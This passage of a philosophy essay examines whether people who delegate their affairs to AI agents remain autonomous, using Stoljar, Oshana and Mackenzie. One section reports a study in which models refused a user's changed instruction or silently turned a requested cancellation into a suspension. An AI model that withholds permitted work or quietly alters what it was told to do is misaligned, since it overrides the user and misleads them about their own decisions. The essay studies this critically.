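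The argument is more convincing about some of the women's reasons than about others. A woman who avoided contraception because of gossip may have known that her neighbours thought sex before marriage was wrong without thinking so herself. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, points out that it is hard in practice to distinguish people who have internalised an oppressive norm from people who merely act on it. The woman who thought pregnancy would make her worth more is a better example for Stoljar, because she seems to have believed the norm herself.

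### What Stoljar changed in 2014

Stoljar returned to the subject in a chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), edited by Veltman and Piper. In a footnote she restates her earlier argument as the conditional claim that if we accept the feminist intuition, we need a strong substantive theory to explain it. This gives someone who thinks that Luker's women were autonomous but mistaken no reason to accept the intuition. She also concedes, following Benson, that she had conflated theories that restrict what an autonomous person may prefer with theories that require normative competence, the ability to recognise which norms are sound. She still thinks that some substantive account is necessary, but no longer that it has to restrict the content of preferences.

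The chapter is mainly about adaptive preferences, and it holds that some of them are autonomous. Stoljar considers two ways such a preference might fail to be autonomous.

The preference may have come from a faulty process, such as indoctrination or manipulation. We can detect this with Dworkin's condition of procedural independence. But Stoljar argues that a procedural theorist can't apply the condition without some moral view of what counts as an adequate education or a decent range of alternatives. She cites Ann Cudd's argument that a purely factual account of coercion can't distinguish a forced choice from a hard one.

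Alternatively, the person may have adapted to options that nobody should have to accept. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband and regarded the abuse as part of a woman's lot. A short person who gives up hope of playing professional basketball has also adapted to their options, but nothing is wrong with that. Nussbaum thinks the difference is that Vasanti had a right to something better. Harriet Baber replies that Vasanti made a sensible calculation, because leaving would have made her homeless. Stoljar can accept that Vasanti calculated well among terrible options, because she thinks autonomy requires more than rationality.

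In 2000, the test required only a false norm behind the preference. With the changes made by 2014, it also requires us to ask how the person came to accept the norm and what else she could have done.

### Applying the test to Esther

The earlier version, which is easier to apply, has three steps.

Esther's low view of her judgement is ambiguous, as it was on Westlund's test. She might think that the agent is more accurate than she is, or that her opinion should carry no weight when someone decides how she will live. Only the second belief resembles the norms that Stoljar has in mind.

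**Is it false?** We can check the first claim against the record. Esther's ten years of tidy accounts suggest that she is underrating herself. Carolyn McLeod, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would count this against Esther's autonomy, because McLeod requires people's trust in themselves to match their actual competence. But the accounts can't settle the second claim. Even if Esther had lost money every year, it would still be up to her whether to spend the rest on a holiday or a new roof. So the second claim is false however bad she is with money and however good AI agents become.

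To find out whether the norm explains Esther's preference, we can ask what she would do if she stopped believing it. If she would keep the agent for her tax return but start choosing her own holidays, the norm explains only part of her delegation. We should also check that she holds the norm herself, because she might use the agent just to stop her family laughing at her for paying her own bills. In our story, she has absorbed the norm. If it is the second claim, and she would decide more for herself without it, her preference fails the test.

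Suppose Ana lets the agent do her tax return because she thinks it is better at tax returns than she is. If she is wrong, she has a false belief about software, which she could correct by comparing two years' returns. Her belief implies nothing about her right to decide what the money is for, so she passes Stoljar's test, and she would still pass if she were terrible at arithmetic.

The test is less informative about the other four. Ben never formed a reason for delegating, so there may be no norm to find, unless he left the defaults on because he assumed it wasn't his place to change them. The verdict on Daniel depends on whether he is simply tired of choosing his goals or thinks they aren't properly his to choose. Farid wanted to delegate before the banks stopped dealing with people, and his reason involved no false norm.

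Carla passes the 2000 version of the test if the provider's reminders only exaggerated how often she forgets bills, because they then gave her a false belief about herself but not a false norm. This seems too lenient. Stoljar's later chapter can handle her case better because it also considers whether manipulation produced the preference.

### When an AI agent really is more accurate

When Stoljar's test is applied to delegation, deferring to software need not be a sign of low self-respect. In some domains the belief that an AI decides better may be true, and then it would be foolish to ignore it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when such deference is rational. On the definition he adopts, an authority must be in a substantially better position than the user in a particular domain, and able to help with something the user wants to know. A system could therefore be an authority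 on X-rays but not on mortgages.

Lange first considers the view that people should replace their own reasons with a reliable system's verdict. The argument is that if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will usually make the result worse. Lange thinks this is too risky with AI, because such systems often can't give reasons that a user could adopt, and they don't show doubt as a human expert might. Their record of success can also make them look infallible.

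He proposes that people treat a system's output as a weighty reason to be combined with their own. They should normally defer to a system that has proved reliable, but hold back in four situations:

- The question falls outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

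In 2025, Lange thought that few systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical-imaging tools came close. Systems have since improved, but greater ability alone would not meet his requirements, which include ongoing reliability checks and some way for users to detect problems.

Under these conditions, Ana's deference about tax could be rational if somebody has tested the agent on returns like hers. But Lange is writing about what to believe, not what to care about. Daniel could accept an agent's accurate prediction that he will be less tired if he sees less of his old friend, and still decide that the friendship is worth being tired for.

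Lange's fourth condition shows how Esther's attitude could make her deference less rational as well as less autonomous. Suppose she has promised to help her niece with college fees, and the agent is about to lock up her savings for five years. The promise is a reason the agent hasn't considered, so she ought to mention it. She will if she only thinks the agent is better with money, but she may say nothing if she thinks her opinions have no place in the decision. Which attitude she has doesn't depend on how much she defers. Even someone who adopted the agent's verdict on every financial question, as she should on the view that Lange rejects, could do so because she judged this the best way to get what she wanted.

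### A norm that applies to everyone

The other difficulty is that the norms Stoljar has in mind are oppressive. According to Rodríguez Apólito, most theorists of oppression think it unjustly constrains people as members of a group, usually to the advantage of another group. She repeats an example of a man who fails to get a job because the boss detests the shade of blue of his shirt, which is unfair but not oppressive. A person who thinks human judgement in general is poor has a low opinion of everyone, including the people who sell AI agents. The sellers may profit from this opinion, but that doesn't make it a norm by which one group oppresses another.

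One response is that perhaps a single person could suffer oppression, since Stoljar leaves open in the Veltman and Piper chapter whether it has to harm a group. A second is that the intuition doesn't depend on oppression at all. Her example of the teenage smoker suggests this, since the idea that smoking is glamorous is false but doesn't obviously oppress anyone. But the second response makes the test very broad. People buy cars, suits and large houses partly because of false ideas about what makes a person respectable, and it would be surprising if they all lacked autonomy in those choices.

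Thomas Hill's diagnosis of servility suggests a better way to apply the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Her mistake is about her moral standing, and she could make it even if her husband did have better taste in clothes. We could test whether Esther makes the same mistake by asking her whether her sister should also leave everything to an agent. If Esther says that her sister is entitled to run her own life and she isn't, she is treating herself as less than an equal. If her family laughed at the girls' opinions and never at the boys', she has probably also absorbed an oppressive norm of the kind Stoljar describes.

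If Esther says that no person's judgement should count for anything, she isn't ranking herself below other people, so Hill's diagnosis doesn't obviously apply. She still believes something false about what people are entitled to decide. But her view is closer to a bad philosophical theory than to servility, and it is less clear that holding it makes her less autonomous.

### Ruling oneself and choosing rightly

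Benson's main objection is that strong substantive accounts confuse ruling oneself with choosing rightly. A fraudster may have thought hard about his career and see nothing wrong with it. He has false views about what he owes other people. If accepting false norms destroyed autonomy, he would lack it, but he seems to be running his own life.

The objection also applies to people who refuse to delegate. Suppose Esther's family taught her brother that a real man manages his own money. He refuses to use an agent, and he loses a lot of money every year. His independence rests on a false norm as much as her deference does, so Stoljar's test should count both preferences as non-autonomous. Khader similarly compares a girl who has absorbed the view that women should not earn an income with a boy who thinks he must earn one because he is a boy. If absorbing the norms of one's society destroys autonomy,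 she says, it is unclear why anyone should value autonomy.

One might reply that a mistake about one's own standing differs from other mistakes, because governing oneself includes taking one's decisions to be one's own to make. Esther has stopped doing that, while the fraudster and her brother haven't. This seems right about Esther, but it doesn't save Stoljar's original argument. It makes the requirement about a person's attitude to herself, which is close to Benson's own view. It also doesn't apply to most of Luker's women, who apparently never doubted that the decision was theirs.

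A better reply uses a distinction that Stoljar accepted in 2014, between having correct values and being able to recognise when a norm is unsound. On this version, autonomy requires the second but not the first. Benson points out that such competence "lies some distance short of perfect evaluative perception", so competent people can still choose badly. Susan Wolf's example of someone who lacks this competence is JoJo, who grew up sharing the values of his father, a sadistic tyrant, so completely that he can't tell right from wrong. The fraudster may be able to see that fraud is wrong and not care, in which case he is autonomous.

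To judge Esther this way, her sister could ask her what she would say to a friend who had also kept tidy accounts for ten years. If Esther can see that it would be absurd to tell the friend that her judgement counted for nothing, she has the ability but hasn't yet applied it to herself. If she can't see it even about the friend, the case that she lacks autonomy is much stronger. Information alone may not help her. Susan Babbitt argues that the Deferential Wife would go on choosing deference even with full information and good reasoning, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is.

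This reply avoids Benson's objection, but it makes the test harder to use because we must distinguish people who can't see that a norm is false from people who have considered the matter and disagree with us. It may not even give the verdict Stoljar wanted about Luker's women. Rodríguez Apólito thinks they were too ambivalent for us to conclude that the norms had blinded them.

Rodríguez Apólito reports that Stoljar, in later work, holds that an oppressive norm can limit people's psychological freedom even when they know it is false. Esther might have decided years ago that her family was wrong about her and still feel sick when she opens a letter from the bank. Rodríguez Apólito agrees that this leaves her less autonomous than someone who never heard the laughter. But she thinks that Esther's ability to recognize that the feeling comes from a false norm already gives her some control over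 it, and that Stoljar gives her too little credit for this.

Khader also worries that calling such people non-autonomous invites others to overrule them. Stoljar replies that a person can lack autonomy in one preference at one time and still be largely able to think and plan, and that coercing her would usually damage whatever autonomy she has. If someone cancelled Esther's agent for her own good, they would be acting on the same low opinion of her judgement that made her want it. Her sister would do better to ask Esther's advice about a mortgage, and to take it if it is good.

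## Oshana's test: whether the person still controls their life

Stoljar's test concerns a norm that Esther has accepted, so Esther could pass it by changing her mind. Marina Oshana thinks a change of mind would not be enough for some people. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she criticised theories that consider only what goes on inside a person's head and argued that autonomy also requires certain relations between the person and the people around them. In her book *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), she holds that people can control their motives without controlling their lives.

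Farid may be in that position. He thinks and feels about delegating exactly as Ana does, so if he has lost autonomy, it must be because of his circumstances.

### What Oshana requires

On Oshana's account, autonomous people have "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to the direction of their lives. They must have this power in practice, so a legal right that everyone ignores would not count. They can still be autonomous without controlling minor matters, such as which day their choir meets. Oshana is describing global autonomy, which concerns a person's life as a whole rather than a single decision.

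Her conditions are roughly these:

1. Nobody coerced the person into their values, and they would still think those values important after critical reflection.
2. They can choose their goals from a range of feasible options.
3. They can resist interference, including manipulation and intimidation, or get others to protect them from it.
4. They can pursue aims that differ from those of people with power over them, without risking a penalty severe enough to stop them.
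5. They have enough money of their own to stay independent of those people.
6. They are not disposed to put such obstacles in their own way.

A procedural theorist could accept the first condition. Most of the others belong to what Oshana calls substantive independence, which a person can lose while their psychology stays the same.

Oshana's best-known example is the woman under the Taliban whom Westlund also discusses. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the woman is not allowed to earn her own living. She has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling, and she can't travel without permission and a male relative. Any sign of independence brings swift and harsh punishment. As Herr explains, Oshana allows that the woman may think clearly, have no problem with self-esteem and accept all this voluntarily. Her original decision to do so may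 even have been autonomous in the local sense. Oshana still denies that she is an autonomous person, because her way of life continues only as long as other people want it to.

Oshana also imagines a prisoner who has just been released and wants to go back. He can reason well, and he now lives in conditions compatible with autonomy. She still counts him as autonomous, since wanting someone else to run your life doesn't take away your autonomy if nobody actually runs it.

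The voluntary slave has what the prisoner wishes for. He may have thought about it for weeks, as Ana did, and chosen slavery autonomously. But his owner now decides where he lives and what he does, and would keep deciding even if the slave became miserable. By Oshana's standard he isn't autonomous, however content he is.

A monk who has taken a vow of obedience is harder to classify. The abbot decides when he gets up, what work he does and whether he may visit his mother. Under Oshana's conditions, a lot depends on what would happen if he left. If he could leave, find work and keep his friends, he has real power over the direction of his life, though very little over his daily routine. If leaving would cost him his home, his income and everyone he knows, his situation is closer to the slave's.

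Oshana says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Rodríguez Apólito concludes that Oshana treats the effects of oppression on people's minds as secondary in judging their autonomy. But Hill's story doesn't say whether the wife could stop deferring if she wanted to. If she could leave her husband next week without hardship, Oshana must be counting how she lives now as well as the power she has but doesn't use. Ana also has power she doesn't use, so it matters for her case whether Oshana counts only that power or also how a person lives now.

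### Farid has Ana's mind and less power

Farid meets the first condition easily. He also has plenty of options, since he can still choose his insurer, his doctor and his job, but he can't deal with any of them himself. A single restriction of this kind needn't matter much. Many people can't buy a house without a solicitor, and they don't seem less autonomous. Farid's case is more serious because the same restriction covers his money, his health and his work, and he can't get around it by going to another bank.

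He does worse on security. If the agent's provider suspended his account by mistake, he couldn't pay his rent, renew a prescription, tell his employer that he was ill or ring anyone to explain. Ana could sort out the same mistake by phone, though it would take her a tedious week.

The fourth condition raises a similar problem. Farid might want to complain to his clinic that the agent keeps booking him with doctors who pay the provider a commission. The clinic accepts complaints only from agents. His agent may well pass the complaint on faithfully, but the provider he is complaining about decides whether it does.

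So Farid fails Oshana's test, although nobody has mistreated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of feudal serfs, whose lord controlled the general and routine aspects of their lives. Farid is much better off than a serf, because he still sets his own aims and no one punishes him for them. His failure is a matter of degree. If he could move to another provider in an afternoon, and a court would quickly restore his access when something went wrong, needing an agent would be more like needing a bank account. Without these protections, his life goes as he wants only while the provider keeps serving him.

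His contentment doesn't help him, for the same reason that the prisoner's longing for his cell does no harm.

### Whether Ana's unused power is enough

Ana has the power Farid lacks, but she doesn't use it. The case of the released prisoner suggests that having the power is enough, since Oshana counts him as autonomous without waiting to see how he uses his freedom. But in the passage Walsh quotes, Oshana denies that people who abdicate their choices are fully autonomous, even if they could still choose.

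We don't have to decide between the two in Ana's case, because she has given up little control. Oshana says that autonomous people direct the important affairs of their lives within a framework of rules or values they have set for themselves. Ana's framework is the short list of aims she gave her agent at the start. The agent works within it, and she checks the results. Her position is closer to an employer's than to the Deferential Wife's, so she passes Oshana's test.

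Daniel could also cancel his agent tomorrow, but the agent wrote his framework. He is as autonomous as Ana if autonomy requires only the power to take back control, but he isn't autonomous if it also requires setting his own goals. The second answer fits Oshana's remarks about abdication better, and it explains why she can judge that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy without first asking whether the wife could get a divorce.

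The remaining three have the same formal power as Ana. Ben probably passes, because his values are his own and he can switch off whatever he likes. Carla can cancel too, but Oshana counts manipulation as an obstacle to autonomy, and Carla had no defence against a campaign she didn't know about. According to Herr, Oshana recognises inner obstacles, such as low self-esteem, as well as social ones. Being able to cancel may not give Esther much power if she would never think it her place to do so.

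Even in Ana's case, a setting labelled "off" doesn't prove that she has power in practice. She may not remember the password to her savings account, or the bank's phone line may have closed. She could find out by taking back one task for a week, such as paying the electricity bill, and seeing whether anyone refuses to deal with her.

### Delegating to gain control

Delegation can also increase a person's power over their life. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that modern life brings people more opportunities, each with more questions to settle. He thinks people who face more decisions than they can handle lose agency, by which he means the ability to act effectively. If a system could make them far better at choosing how to achieve their goals, refusing it might eventually destroy their faith in their own agency, especially if they compete with people who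 use one.

Imagine a woman who works nights and looks after her father. She has a drawer full of unopened envelopes, and one contains a notice that her health insurance is about to lapse. No one interferes with her, and in theory she makes all her own decisions, but her insurance will lapse without her having chosen to drop it. An AI agent that opened the envelopes and asked her two questions a week would give her more control over her money and her health, so on Oshana's account she could become more autonomous by delegating.

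Koralus sees an opposite danger, which he calls "autocomplete for life", in agents that steer people. He takes autonomy to mean ownership of one's judgements. To keep it, people should aim for judgements that would hold up under the questions they ought to take seriously, whether or not anyone has asked them. In his example, someone who has stocked a fridge with care can take whatever is in it and expect the choice to hold up on later reflection. But a delivery app that advertises today's most popular dish may get a hurried customer to order for fear of missing out, a reason the customer would reject on reflection.

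Ana's instruction about salt works much like the well-stocked fridge. But Koralus's argument only partly applies to her, because he is defending software that supports people's judgement, not software that replaces it. His model is a philosophy tutor, who raises the important questions and leaves the student to answer them. He also thinks people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An agent that made enough of those decisions for its user could narrow the standards the user would judge it by. This risk is small for someone who delegates the choice of an insurer but considerable for Daniel.

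Koralus adds that users should own their systems, that nobody should be able to alter them without permission or cut off the service, and that neither companies nor governments should be able to use them for coercion. These requirements come close to Oshana's conditions on security and independence, applied to software. An agent that met them would make Farid's life much less precarious, even if his bank still refused to speak to him.

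### Changing an earlier instruction

To take back control, a delegator usually has to tell the agent something that conflicts with what they told it before. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what language models do when that happens.

Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive defended the decision, wavered about it or came to regret it, and then asked for a message that went against what he had been saying. If he had defended the decision or wavered, for example, he asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. The models supplied a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. Claude usually withheld the message and asked the executive to explain himself or reconsider. Yang also gave five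 of the models the same requests with no prior conversation, and they fulfilled all 130. This suggests that the models withheld messages because the requests conflicted with the earlier conversation, not because of the requests themselves.

In 71 of the 197 messages that the models did supply, Yang found changes that the executive hadn't asked for. Most of these softened the message without altering the decision. The models did worse in a further test, in which a simulated founder discussed taking a company public, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board that the company would stay private. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. In 45 the models withheld the email, and in the other 36 they wrote one that announced something else, such as a pause.

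Yang then ran an experiment with 360 adults in the United States to see what people do with such messages. The participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and wrote a letter with an AI assistant recommending the startup to other investors. When a major backer pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant followed a script that differed across six groups.

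In one group of 60, the assistant complied, and 53 people sent the cancellation. In another group of 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the difference. Forty-five people sent that letter and 7 sent a real cancellation. This group rated its assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the first group rated theirs. In three other groups, the assistant openly challenged the decision. Only 47% to 60% of people sent a letter, depending on the group, but every letter was a real cancellation.

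It isn't clear how many people in the suspension group had been misled. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still meant to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so some may have noticed the change and liked it. Even in the compliant group, 43% ended up preferring suspension. The money was imaginary, there was only one scenario, and participants couldn't edit the letter, though they could ask for changes. Yang also excluded 125 people who took part during a technical incident and finished suspiciously fast, but including them made little difference to the result for the suspension letter.

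The experiment still shows how someone could lose de facto power without noticing. Suppose Ana tells her agent to close a savings account, but it instead writes to the bank to pause her contributions. She would believe she had used her power to change course, and the weekly summary might support that belief. If the agent had argued with her, she could have argued back. To catch the substitution, she has to read the letter as well as the summary.

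An agent can hold someone to an earlier instruction without taking power from them. Yang also collected public reports of such behaviour. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn the system's design had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Like Odysseus, the programmer had asked for this in advance, but the founder in Yang's test had not.

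### Losing control without anyone taking it

Neither the agent nor its provider needs to have done anything to put Farid where he is. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen to whole societies without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to keep them running. As AI replaces human work and thought, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice may weaken too. The paper describes a future risk, but a small version of the same process would be enough to put one person in Farid's position.

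No bank set out to trap him. Each may have found that AI agents were cheaper to serve than people, and that hardly anyone still rang. Ana is one of the people who stopped ringing. She can take back her finances only if the bank keeps a phone line open, which it will do only if enough customers use it. People who are content to delegate could therefore remove one another's alternatives without meaning to, even if each of them was fully autonomous when they began.

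Oshana asks only whether Farid has power over his life. She doesn't need to say that somebody else is running it, which would be odd if nobody chose this outcome. Garnett has defended a purely social account, on which people are autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to impose their wills on them. The two accounts differ on Joseph Raz's example of a woman alone on a desert island who is hounded by a wild animal. Raz thinks she can't be autonomous with so few options, and Oshana's conditions support him. On a purely social account she hasn't lost autonomy, because nobody else is on the island and the animal isn't imposing its will on her in the relevant sense.

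Farid's bank is a bit like the animal, since it limits him without trying to rule him. But his provider knows he can't leave, so it could raise its prices or steer his spending, and he would find it hard to resist. Both accounts therefore count against Farid's being autonomous, but they suggest different remedies. On the purely social view, competition between a dozen honest providers would solve most of the problem. Oshana would still ask whether he could do anything important without one of them.

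It is also hard to say when Farid lost his autonomy. Perhaps his bank closed its phone line in March, his clinic followed in June, and his employer took another year. Each time, he lost only the ability to run one kind of errand. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, treats autonomous people as socially embedded and extended in time, which seems a better way to think about Farid than looking for the day he lost his autonomy. The whole sequence matters, including whether he could have seen where it was leading and kept some alternative open. By the same reasoning, if a provider's breakdown leaves Ana helpless for an afternoon, she doesn't stop being autonomous for those hours.

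### Equality, respect and paternalism

Christman objected in 2004 that Oshana builds an egalitarian ideal into her account, because only an egalitarian political arrangement is compatible with as much independence from those with power as she requires. One reply is that her conditions require enough power, not equal power. The chairman of Farid's bank could have a thousand times Farid's influence without reducing Farid's autonomy, provided that Farid could still open an account. Oshana's conditions also don't restrict what people want, as the prisoner's case shows. But they do rule out autonomy in any settled hierarchy whose members can't pursue aims of their own, even if everyone in it is happy, so Christman is right that her account takes a side on how people should live together.

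Whether that is a fault depends on what we need the concept of autonomy for. Uma Narayan wants to limit the state's power to interfere with people's choices, so she would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Farid's choices are obviously autonomous by that standard, and no official may take over his affairs on the ground that they aren't. A standard meant to limit interference has to be easy to meet, as Christman's basic autonomy is, but it is much less useful for explaining what the banks have taken from Farid.

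Other critics find it disrespectful to tell people who are content with their position that they aren't governing themselves. Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this restricts their education and movement, but say it gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. They have already weighed the facts that an outsider would cite. Some philosophers, including Stoljar, reply that saying someone lacks autonomy isn't disrespectful in itself. This reply seems right about Farid, because telling him that he can't get out gives him a fact about banks that he may not have known. It is less convincing about women who know their situation well and disagree with the outsider about what it means.

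Khader has another way to criticise such arrangements. On her account, people can hold adaptive preferences and still be autonomous. She objects to these preferences because they are bad for people, measured against a modest idea of human flourishing. We could then object to Farid's situation without denying that he governs himself, but only if it were bad for him, and Farid is flourishing. His bills are paid, his health is good and he sings on Wednesdays. Khader would find little wrong until the provider let him down, whereas Oshana can object now.

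Herr also objects more generally that self-government isn't a universal ideal. She discusses the women's mosque movement in Egypt, as the anthropologist Saba Mahmood described it. Its members teach and study religion in mosques, where women had not previously held public meetings. They also train themselves in modesty, patience and fear of God until obedience becomes second nature. Herr thinks Oshana would have to call them non-autonomous because they impose conformist expectations on themselves. Following Mahmood, she compares them to a pianist who submits to a teacher and to years of painful practice to play well. Herr concludes that autonomy is an ideal for people raised in liberal societies, but that people everywhere share the capacity to tell right from wrong.

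The pianist example shows that Oshana's sixth condition is too broad if it covers every restriction people place on themselves, since it would then cover even Ana's rule about salt. The condition is more plausible if it covers only restrictions that people could no longer lift. Herr's wider point means that Oshana's verdict that someone lacks autonomy isn't automatically a criticism. It doesn't show that the verdict is false, since people can lack autonomy and not miss it. Farid could accept that he no longer controls his life and say that he never cared much about controlling it.

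Diana Meyers points out that some people thrive on defying a restrictive society, and Rodríguez Apólito similarly thinks Oshana's account leaves too little room for resistance. Rodríguez Apólito proposes using a substantive test only for domination, where people can't undo the imbalance of power with the freedom they have left. Where reflection can still change something, she would use a revised procedural test. She is writing about oppression, which Farid may not suffer from, but her distinction fits these cases well, because reflection might lead Esther to start choosing her own holidays but wouldn't get Farid's bank to answer the phone.

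Critics also say that the account permits paternalism, since other people seem to have less reason to defer to the choices of someone who isn't autonomous. This worry is easy to answer in Farid's case, because the obvious remedy is to make banks keep a counter open and clinics answer the phone. This overrules the banks, but Farid can still keep his agent. The worry is harder to answer if Ana wants to sign a contract that permanently gives up her power to cancel, perhaps in return for a lower fee. Oshana's account gives a reason to forbid such contracts, as the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, even though Ana might sign after weeks of careful thought. It gives no reason to stop her using the agent under a contract she can end.

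## Mackenzie's test: control, self-direction and authority judged separately

Farid is no longer autonomous on Oshana's account but still is on Christman's. Catriona Mackenzie's view suggests that each account describes part of autonomy. Her chapter "Three Dimensions of Autonomy" (2014, in a collection edited by Veltman and Piper) separates control over one's circumstances, self-direction, and the authority to speak for oneself. Someone can do well in one of these and badly in another, so her test rates each delegator on all three instead of giving a single pass or fail.

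### Seven conditions in three groups

Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, counts seven conditions in her account.

Self-determination means having the freedom and opportunity to make important choices about one's life and carry them out. The freedom condition covers the usual personal and political liberties and freedom from coercion, manipulation and exploitation. The opportunity condition requires real access to things like education, work and health care. Both conditions concern a person's circumstances, and Mackenzie drew on Oshana for them.

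Self-governance means being able to make choices that express who one is. Its competence condition includes skills such as self-control, critical thought and understanding information. Mackenzie adds some that other theorists often neglect, such as interpreting one's own emotions and imagining a different life. The authenticity condition concerns a person's practical identity, the picture of herself that makes her life and actions seem worthwhile to her. For this condition, Mackenzie adopts Christman's standard of non-alienation.

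Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. People must be ready to answer for their reasons, much as Westlund requires, and must have self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem. They also need social recognition, which means that other people and institutions treat them as entitled to decide for themselves.

Mackenzie rejects the usual search for a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions for autonomy. She thinks any short list has counterexamples, and that the importance of each condition depends on why we are asking whether someone is autonomous. A surgeon who wants Ana's consent to an operation needs to know that she understands it, but not who chose her insurer. We might also ask about Ana's whole life, one area of it such as money, or a single decision. People can meet each condition to different degrees, and strength in one can partly make up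 for weakness in another.

### Two patients and a professor

Self-authorisation is the least familiar of the three dimensions, and Mackenzie had worked on it earlier under the name of normative authority. *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (Mackenzie 2019), the Spanish translation of a 2008 article, compares two hospital patients who wanted to refuse treatment.

Mrs B was paralysed from the neck down and asked her doctors to switch off her ventilator. She had thought hard about the decision, partly because it troubled her as a Christian, and she was sure it was hers to make. The hospital disputed her competence until the High Court ruled in her favour in 2002. Mrs H, whom Mackenzie bases on a real clinical case, had lost a leg to bone cancer. Her doctors thought she had a good chance of surviving for some time, but she said she wanted no more treatment if the cancer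 spread. Her husband had left her because he was ashamed of her disability, and she felt worthless without him.

Each request expressed how the woman saw herself. Mackenzie accepts Mrs B's authority over her decision but doubts Mrs H's, because Mrs H doesn't think of herself as anyone's equal, can't trust herself enough to imagine another future, and sees no value in her life apart from her marriage. People develop and keep self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem through their relations with others, and Mrs H's marriage had worn hers away. Mrs B had plenty of all three but still needed a judge, because the hospital wouldn't accept that the decision was hers.

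Mackenzie thinks the staff should try to understand how things look to Mrs H and help her find other reasons to live, perhaps as a grandmother or through her talent for sewing. She doesn't conclude that they should overrule Mrs H. She also limits her doubt to the reasons Mrs H gave and to that stage of the treatment. This limit matters because many people have low self-esteem, and it would be alarming if they all lost the right to refuse treatment. Like Christman, Mackenzie sets only a minimal threshold for protection against state paternalism, so people can fall well short of personal autonomy and still keep that protection.

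The same article describes a professor who has a strong sense of authority over her work but is quite comfortable letting her husband make all the family's financial decisions. Mackenzie uses her to show that this sense of authority can vary from one area of life to another, but doesn't say why the professor is comfortable. She resembles Ana if she would just rather write lectures, and Esther if she thinks a wife has no business making financial decisions, a belief her distinguished career could easily hide.

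### The six profiles

These profiles cover each person's life as a whole.

| Person | Self-determination | Self-governance | Self-authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | High: she can take back any task | High: she chose her aims and can still judge the results | High: she answers for herself and trusts her judgement |
| Ben | High: he can switch off whatever he likes | Uncertain: he is able to reflect on delegating but never has | Probably high: nothing suggests that he doubts his right to decide |
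| Carla | Mixed: she can cancel, but the provider manipulated her | Doubtful: she might reject her wish to delegate if she knew its history | Fairly high: she gives her own reasons, though the reminders may have weakened her self-trust |
| Daniel | High: he can cancel tomorrow | Declining: the agent supplies more and more of the values he would reflect with | Doubtful: he may refer questions about his aims back to the agent |
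| Esther | High on paper: she has Ana's settings and options | Mixed: she thought carefully, but from a picture of herself that she might reject | Low: she thinks her own judgement counts for little |
| Farid | Low: he can't manage his money, health or work without an agent | High: he thinks and feels as Ana does | Mixed: he respects himself, but the institutions won't deal with him |

One campaign by the provider counts against Carla in several entries because, as Penczek points out, manipulating people violates their freedom and also fails to treat them as entitled to decide for themselves. Mackenzie can therefore answer the manipulation objection, since even Carla's wholehearted acceptance can't make up for what she lacks in control and authority.

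Some writers on AI policy use only two dimensions, an internal one that covers competence and authenticity, and an external one that covers meaningful options and the power to act on them. These correspond closely to self-governance and self-determination. Two dimensions may be enough for a regulator, since they separate rules against manipulation from rules that keep people in control. They work less well for Esther. She has the same options as Ana, so her trouble would have to count as a problem of authenticity, like Carla's. But Carla needs somebody to show her the provider's plan, whereas Esther could read all the company's documents and still think that her opinion didn't matter.

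### Ana after ten years without practice

Ana scores well for self-governance partly because she ran her own affairs until recently. Suppose she then goes ten years without comparing insurance policies, reading a bank statement or writing a difficult letter. Her aims are the same and all the settings still work. Then the agent's provider goes out of business, and she has two weeks to choose health insurance.

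Ana may find that she has forgotten how to fill in the forms, but this hardly matters because a friend can help her. It is worse if she can't tell a good policy from a bad one, because her Sunday reviews must then have been a formality for years. She may also not know how much risk she is willing to live with, since she used to work that out by making such choices. Mackenzie's competence condition is about the skills people need to live by their own values, so forgetting how to fill in the forms is the least serious of these losses.

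Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, also think some lost skills are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may have lost nothing that matters if she now writes better code with an assistant. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and control over their values. They leave aside the parts of autonomy that go beyond self-governance, and they write mainly about people who take an AI system's advice into account in their own decisions. Ana has handed over more than most of the people they describe.

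Their argument begins with AI mistakes that are hard to see. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to pause an MRI scan when they notice that the patient isn't holding their breath. AI systems seldom give such warnings, so users can't easily tell when to rely on them and when to start checking. In Ana's weekly summary, "health insurance renewed" would look the same whether the policy suited her or didn't cover her heart medicine.

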